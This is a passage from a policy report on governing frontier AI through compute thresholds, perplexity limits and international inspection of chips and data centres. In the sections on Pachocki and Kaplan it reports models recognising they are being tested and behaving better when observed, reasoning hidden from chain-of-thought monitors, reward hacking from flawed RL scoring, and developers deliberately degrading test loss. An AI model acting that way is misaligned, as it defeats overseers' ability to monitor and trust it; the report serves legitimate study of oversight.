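A compute threshold also costs very little to apply. A start-up that has never spent more than a few million dollars on training knows it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP without paying anyone to test its models. People can disagree about which compute counts, since a developer may also use compute to generate training data or refine a finished model. But a law can define this, and the disagreement is narrower than one about whether a model is dangerous.

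### The lines that legislators have drawn

Three well-known rules have used a compute threshold:

| Rule | Line | What it sets off | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Duties in force since August 2025; under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |
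| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the weights and its safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

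New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's training figures. Each of these rules uses compute only to determine when its requirements apply, and none makes a developer ask permission to train.

Developers know their compute in advance, so the European rule can require early notice. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will cross it, which can be well before training ends. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is not that capable, and the Commission can designate a sufficiently capable model that falls below the threshold.

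The American order set a second threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a biological model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute of a general one. They were probably right that the type of data matters, so no single FLOP threshold can indicate danger for all models.

### Why training compute has become a worse guide

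On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less compute than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining. So a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss some of the world's best models even when it counts every stage of training.

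"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and outsiders cannot calculate them because large developers keep training compute secret. He acknowledged that the disclosure had a competitive downside. It also makes Anthropic look efficient, which is good for business, but the company has been asking since June for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models.

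#### Better algorithms

The main reason for the low figures is that developers have learned to get more from each operation, which Epoch AI calls software efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead used scores across many benchmarks and found higher rates that were broadly consistent with earlier work.

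At threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ after

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

In the earlier example, a site with 10,000 H100s needed 29 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need about 290 days to reach today's capability at 10²⁶ FLOP, but a little over two years from now it could reach the same capability in a month on the same chips. The annual halving assumed in previous examples is slower than this, so it is a cautious rate. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the threshold would have to drop by a factor of ten every year to keep covering models of the same capability.

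These figures are for training. The price of *using* a model of a given ability has fallen faster, partly because chips have become cheaper and companies compete on price, so using that rate to adjust a training threshold would be a mistake.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the problem to get worse as AI takes on more of the research. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run or limiting the speed of its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it. However, the link between a model's ability and the size of the training run that produced it has weakened.

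#### Reinforcement learning

Developers used to get most of a model's ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. They now follow this with a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with developers' greater use of RL.

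SB 53 and the AI Act both count training done after pretraining, including reinforcement learning (RL), towards a model's total compute. But they count every FLOP equally, even though a FLOP of RL may add much more or much less capability than a FLOP of pretraining.

#### Compute at the time of use

A model can also do better if it spends longer on each problem. OpenAI showed in 2024 that its o1 model solved mathematics problems more accurately when it reasoned for longer before answering. A training threshold does not count the compute used for this reasoning, which is small compared with the threshold. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A hundred such attempts use about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

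#### Distillation

A developer can avoid most of the cost of developing a skill from scratch by training its model on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model solved 47%.

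The base model was pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the formula above took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each of DeepSeek's examples was 10,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would add only 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the total. The result is still well below even the European threshold. A recital in the AI Act says that compute used to generate synthetic data should count, but a developer that buys or copies the answers of another company's model may not know how much compute went into them.

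#### What a lower line can still do

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would restore much of the coverage that the 10²⁶ threshold has lost, though if training efficiency improves threefold a year, the gain would last only about two years. A legislature could let the agency lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would cover more companies with ordinary models, because their training runs grow as the threshold falls.

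backslashN sees a more serious consequence for international agreements. "Plan A", the proposal for a coordinated delay mentioned earlier, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than its designers thought, clusters too small to attract monitoring will become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. On Nesov's guess, Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods introduced since then are worth about a threefold saving, in which case matching it would still take 10²⁶. That gives some reassurance about 2026, but another two years at the same rate would bring the figure down to about 10²⁵.

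### Perplexity, and its connection to compute

The alternative that OpenAI put forward in November 2026 comes from pretraining itself. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next, in text it had not seen before:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th one. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

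Researchers usually report the average before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss. OpenAI uses this number, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). It tested its models on its internal source code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 48% for the unreleased model.

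Loss is tied to compute by what researchers call scaling laws. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls predictably along a power-law curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. When they divide compute sensibly between model and data, the relationship is roughly

loss = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−0.15)

where *C* is training compute, *k* is a constant and *E* is a floor set by the text itself, since no model can know exactly which word a writer will choose. The exponent comes from a fit that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, and it varies with the data and the method. With this exponent, ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor by about 29%.

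An algorithm that makes each operation ten times as effective lowers a model's loss as much as ten times the compute would. A FLOP threshold would not capture that improvement, but perplexity would reflect it. For this reason, an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from greater efficiency.

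### Pachocki's case for a shared yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training it to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data, and that developers' other techniques mostly make use of what this training produces. If this is right, progress in prediction is the best single sign of what future models will be able to do.

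The argument has some practical attractions. A single number covers a broad range of abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test, and it keeps changing after models reach top scores on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when a model has not yet learned to act as an agent.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He does not know what those capabilities will be, but he expects models at that level to detect more often that they are being tested, and current auditing methods to work less well. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's unreleased November model is 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Another drop of that size would bring it to 0.703, just above Pachocki's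 range.

He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that he did not say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman included capability limits in OpenAI's wider statement.

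*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, they do not show which abilities a model has, they miss progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Models are hard to compare mostly for technical reasons. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and according to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 100-word passage, and each has a total loss of 130. If the first model's company divides the passage into 130 tokens, that model's loss is 1.0 per token and its perplexity is 2.7. If the second model's company divides it into 200 tokens, that model's loss is 0.65 per token and its perplexity is 1.9. The second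 model would appear far more advanced and would reach a common limit much sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or bytes instead of tokens removes the discrepancy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test data.

It is harder to know what a change in the score means. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more useful. The opposite has happened since the start of 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that METR estimated OpenAI's loss was falling four to ten times as fast as it had from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability did not speed up to match. Some of the discrepancy may come from the measurements. OpenAI said it had little unseen data for the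 test, and the researcher Toby Ord suspected that this might have affected the shape of the curve.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised Pachocki for publishing the data, released Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

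#### It misses what happens after pretraining

Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
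| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not comparable. The capability scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

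A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Over longer periods the two measures move together, as the Anthropic figures show, so loss is a reasonable guide to a company's progress since 2024. But a regulator would have to decide which of two models from the same year is stronger, and loss is a poor guide to that.

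Larsen and colleagues see this as a reason to add other limits, not to reject the limit on loss. But they think it is plausible that further post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a limit on loss could fail to prevent the outcome it was meant to delay, even if every developer complied with it.

#### It is easy to game

Developers normally try to lower a model's loss, but under a limit based on loss, a company would benefit from a model that looked worse at prediction than it was. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite.

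A developer could also make a subtler change by training its model to give one token in every hundred a twentieth of the probability it otherwise would. This would raise the average loss by 0.01 × ln 20, or about 0.03, which is as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's November model.

机器之心 lists less obvious ways to raise pretraining loss from Kaplan's post, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training or using a training objective other than predicting the next token. A company could have honest reasons for either, so an auditor might find it hard to call them cheating. Kaplan's main point is that customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

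That argument is good for models on sale but much weaker for a model that a company keeps for its own research, because no customer sees the score and the company can restore the model's full ability after the test. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Davidmanheim thought that a pretrained model's loss was harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

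#### It would push developers towards RL

A limit that applied only to pretraining would give companies a reason to put a smaller pretrained model through much more RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks where a model's performance is scored. A scoring mistake in even one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended result, and more RL reinforces the habit.

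Kaplan supported this with four recent Claude models that had gone through similar post-training. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when it knew it was being observed.

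Pachocki's concern supports the opposite conclusion, because a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has published conclusive evidence about which danger is greater. Kaplan's prediction that a pretraining limit would give companies an incentive to spend more on RL does not depend on whether doing so is safe.

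Another weakness of a limit on loss, shared by most limits on models, is that researchers could keep finding better training methods while it was in force. A company that later broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but would prefer one that also slowed research on algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same LessWrong post as Davidmanheim, would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

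Anthropic's counterproposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability scores taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes how a company allocates its compute. Embedded evaluators would check the figures. Together, these measures describe progress better than any single number, but an international body would have to negotiate several thresholds instead of one.

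### What an inspector could check without trusting the developer

An outside inspector can rule out some training runs by counting chips. A site with 1,000 H100s can perform at most 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take at least about three years. The inspector can be sure of this without seeing any of the owner's records. The method is nearly useless at a site with 100,000 H100s, which could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a day. The inspector would know that the owner could have trained a covered model, but not whether it did.

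An inspector who has the model can check its perplexity with little compute. Testing a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than an hour and a half on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. The inspector can choose a secret text, so the developer cannot prepare for it. But the test requires the pretrained model as it was before RL, which the developer does not have to release or even keep. Ruling out sabotage would also be far more intrusive than counting chips. Larsen and colleagues say auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether hidden ability emerged.

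Capability tests need less access, since an inspector can ask a model secret questions without holding its weights. But the inspector can't easily tell whether the model is performing as well as it can, or whether the company has kept back a better one. Anthropic's figures show that keeping back a better model is ordinary. Its unreleased model from August 2026 already had almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by December.

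Of the three measures, only compute can help an inspector assess a model they have never seen, while capability is the best guide to how dangerous a known model is. That favours using a low compute threshold to decide which developers must come forward, then tests to decide how strictly to treat each model. Compute's inaccuracy is easier to tolerate in this role because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold only pays for an unnecessary test, whereas a compute limit that made the same mistake would stop the model altogether. Because inspectors can now learn less from a single training run, the threshold would work better if it also covered developers whose total compute for research and training was large, even if no single run crossed it.

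Any scheme that goes beyond counting chips will also have to deal with secrecy. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and disclose that the report had been redacted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. American regulators might accept that, but the Chinese government would have much less reason to.

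## Whether chips and data centres could be tracked and inspected across borders

In 2023 Altman and his co-authors argued that an international agency was feasible partly because compute and energy use could be tracked, but they did not describe how an agency would track them. Researchers have since worked out much of the detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: bringing every new chip into a monitored facility, finding chips that their owners have hidden, and preventing misuse of the monitored ones. It compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that most of the suggested measures concern chips inspectors already know about. Fewer address hidden chips, although finding them is the task that fails first as dangerous models come to need less compute.

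### Counting chips from the factory onwards

An agency could start at the factories, because few can make advanced AI chips. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply depends on three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest monitoring memory production, processor fabrication and every later step up to the assembled server. Each chip design uses a fixed amount of memory, so a manufacturer that under-reported its chip output would have to explain where the rest of its memory went.

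Sales records show who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. A government that could demand the manufacturers' records should be able to trace more.

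Counting finished chips gives an agency a total to check other records against, but it does not show where a chip went after its first sale. It also requires access to factories in several countries. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China would also have to open its growing chip industry to inspectors. The obstacles are mostly legal and political, since the counting needs little new technology.

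### Registering large clusters

In a July 2025 study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues explain that every chip in a registry would need an identifier that is hard to copy. Nvidia's H100 already contains a secret digital key that could serve as one, although experts disagree about how hard such keys are to steal. If inspectors only needed to update the registry on occasional visits, they could put glitter glue on each chip and photograph the random pattern.

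The registry would record only what owners declare. Inspectors could check it against the factory count, because every chip they account for reduces the number that someone could be hiding. The two totals would have to match very closely. If a country bought a million H100s and registered 97% of them, the missing 30,000 could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about ten days at the speed assumed in earlier examples. Owners might say that the missing chips had broken, so Scher and colleagues would count every broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

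### Checking where the chips are

A chip can help to prove its own location. An agency's server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another machine near the server could then answer in its place.

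Scher and colleagues note that current chips would need new firmware (the low-level software built into a device) for location checks, and that owners could decline to install it. They also doubt that the chips' security would withstand a determined government. Location checks are therefore more useful against private smugglers than against a state that is cheating.

Other checks need no change to the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres, including live tours in which a remote auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. It also suggests asking buyers to return specific, randomly chosen chips at short notice. If a buyer has secretly resold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that the buyer no longer has. The paper classes video inspection as relatively established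 and the return requests as novel. It presents both as ways to enforce export controls, and says they could later help verify an international agreement.

Armed forces would object to any method that reveals the exact location of their chips to a rival. For such cases, Harack and colleagues suggest less precise location checks, or holding a government responsible for a chip without requiring it to say where the chip is.

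### Finding sites that nobody registered

Satellites can pick out a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large sites and located facilities that hold 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. An intelligence agency could find many more, but Epoch traced a much larger share of the chips to an owner than to a location, which suggests that it is much easier to learn who has chips than where they are.

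Inspectors could also look for large data centres through their electricity supply. The largest sites need transmission lines that satellites can see, and burying the lines would be slow and also visible. Inspectors would also have to visit other heavy users of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they had not been converted into data centres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for detecting large clusters in general, but found no published study of how often other computing would be mistaken for AI training.

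Scher and colleagues estimate how the difficulty grows as clusters shrink:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

These times are shorter than earlier examples would suggest because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic but runs about twice as fast on an H100. An inspector calculating the most computation a site could have done would have to allow for this faster speed.

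Even at the slower speed used earlier, a site at the edge of satellite detection could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. That is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took, so a secret project could now train a near-frontier model in a building that satellites might miss. An agency would have to rely on people to find it, such as the technicians who installed the cooling or an employee willing to report it, and a small site employs fewer of them.

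### Inspecting a data centre in person

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare them with the registry and see how the cables connect them. Harack and colleagues expect this to expose fewer secrets than Cold War arms-control inspections did, because someone looking at server racks learns the layout and inventory but cannot see code or model weights. Such visits need trained people more than new technology, so they could begin soon after governments agreed to them.

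There are too many chips to inspect each one often. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors examine a whole site once, return to check any hardware the owner later repairs or replaces, and make other visits at random or when they suspect a breach.

Inspectors cannot tell from visiting a data centre what its chips have computed. They also cannot be certain that a chip does only what its designer says. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip.

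### Establishing what the chips have been doing

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as ready to use, but they do not cover a developer's own data centres. Software can also estimate what a cluster is doing from its power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Even without any disguise, if 10 of 1,000 jobs were AI training and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would wrongly flag about 50 jobs and correctly flag 9 or 10.

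A more direct method is to have the chip count its own operations. The H100 has counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

Harack and colleagues prefer to avoid new on-chip devices, partly because a government could not be sure that a rival's chips had no hidden functions. Their method uses either security features that some chips already have or recording equipment on the network cables:

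1. As data passes through, the equipment turns each piece into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment. The inspector keeps the code and the owner keeps the data. The code does not reveal the data, but the owner cannot later substitute something else without the mismatch showing.
2. The owner sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
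3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes and test whether the work followed the agreed rules.
4. The inspector learns the result of the test without seeing the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network version by putting the recorder on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A recorder there would cover the whole cluster, so inspectors would not need a device on every server.

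Estimates of readiness differ because they concern different equipment. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of concentrated work. But they rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if governments adopted them immediately, and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Ansari, who gives more weight to on-chip devices, concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. Both assessments imply that an agreement made soon would have to start with inspectors, cameras and paperwork. Inspectors would sometimes have to insist that a cluster's owner switch it off to be certain that it was not training a forbidden model.

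### What nuclear inspectors have that chip inspectors would lack

Unlike uranium enrichment, a finished training run leaves no physical traces, and the owner can delete the run's files. An AI agency would therefore have to collect its evidence while the chips were running. The IAEA's use of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals shows that constant monitoring is possible on a large scale.

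Nuclear material is also much rarer than chips. Few organisations have a legitimate reason to hold enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business. An unexplained stock of chips is therefore less alarming than one of plutonium, because it might belong to a start-up with poor records.

Chips have some advantages over nuclear material, however. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, while measurements at a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk always have some error. AI chips also become obsolete or wear out within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. Ansari argues that an AI agency should copy the IAEA's standard for its equipment, which is that tampering must be detectable. Equipment that a government could not tamper with would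 be much harder to build.

### A draft treaty that relies on compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines nearly all of these methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. Their agreement would prevent the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers could make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and initially be the only members of its Executive Council.

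The draft sets its limits in FLOP:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, and about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues use compute as a proxy for capability, as Altman suggested in 2023.

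The agreement would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single rack of newer Nvidia chips exceeds the limit. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits, because 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. The agreement would also stop production at any chip factory that inspectors could not monitor.

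Inspectors would continuously monitor the declared facilities. If they suspected a secret site, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit the team within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own intelligence operations, gives them all the information the coalition collects, and forbids members to hide sites from each other's satellites.

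A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up its chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of any country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. The Council would review the action afterwards.

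Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### What the lab leaders' proposals leave out

The table compares the draft with the lab leaders' proposals:

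| Element | Draft treaty | Altman and OpenAI | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Limits on capability, perhaps measured by perplexity; no starting level | A possible slowdown; no measure | Tests above 10²⁵ FLOP; a wait before a new model helps to build the next; a pacing rule without a stated measure |
| Count of new chips | From the factory to a declared site | Tracking of compute and energy in 2023, without details; absent from the 2026 standards | None | None, though he supports export controls and a bill to locate exported chips |
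| Register of clusters | Above 16 H100s | None | None | None |
| Search for hidden sites | Satellites, power data, intelligence and whistleblowers | None beyond the tracking suggested in 2023 | A monitoring agency in the CERN plan, without a stated method | None |
| Inspection | Of data centres, continuously and on suspicion | Of AI systems in 2023; shared tests in 2026 | Of models before release | Of models before release, and of companies by embedded evaluators |
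| Response to a breach | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, finally, force | No stated penalty | Eventually, no access to the American market | The government can block a release; no stated penalty for a coalition member that cheats |

None of the three leaders has described how to find an undeclared cluster. Amodei's evaluators could see what a company's chips were doing, which is more than most outside methods would show, but only at companies that let them in.

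The lab leaders may not need everything in the draft, because most of their proposals aim for less. An agency checking a slowdown of a year or two among a few known companies would mainly have to watch the largest clusters, which it could find with sales records and satellites. But a government that secretly wanted to overtake those companies could use a smaller site, so a slowdown that included China would need a search for hidden clusters even if it lasted only a year.

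### Objections and replies

#### Many chips have already disappeared

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Such a wide range shows how poorly chips are tracked at present. Even 100,000 H100s in a single cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. An agency set up now would therefore start with a serious gap in its records.

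However, the smuggling took place under rules that made it easy. As Ansari points out, American export controls include no way to verify who uses a chip, or for what, after its sale. China also had no obligation to find the chips, whereas a treaty would give it one. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy back undeclared chips, including broken ones, and use undercover operations against dealers. These measures could work well against private owners but would do little about chips that a government had decided to hide, and the agency would have to wait for those to wear out.

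#### Developers can spread training over many sites

Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so an agency could not ignore small sites.

Within registered data centres, random checks are a good way to catch a developer who splits a forbidden run into small jobs. If the run is split into 1,000 jobs and inspectors examine 1% of all jobs, the chance that they miss every piece is about 0.004%, provided they can recognise one.

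A developer could divide 10,000 H100s among 625 unregistered sites, with 16 chips at each, few enough to escape the draft treaty's register. The draft closes this loophole legally by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and it bans research on training methods that would make such splitting easier. Enforcement would still require detecting the split. A company would struggle to keep 625 sites secret, but a government with thousands of buildings and its own communications network might manage it.

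#### Inspectors could learn secrets

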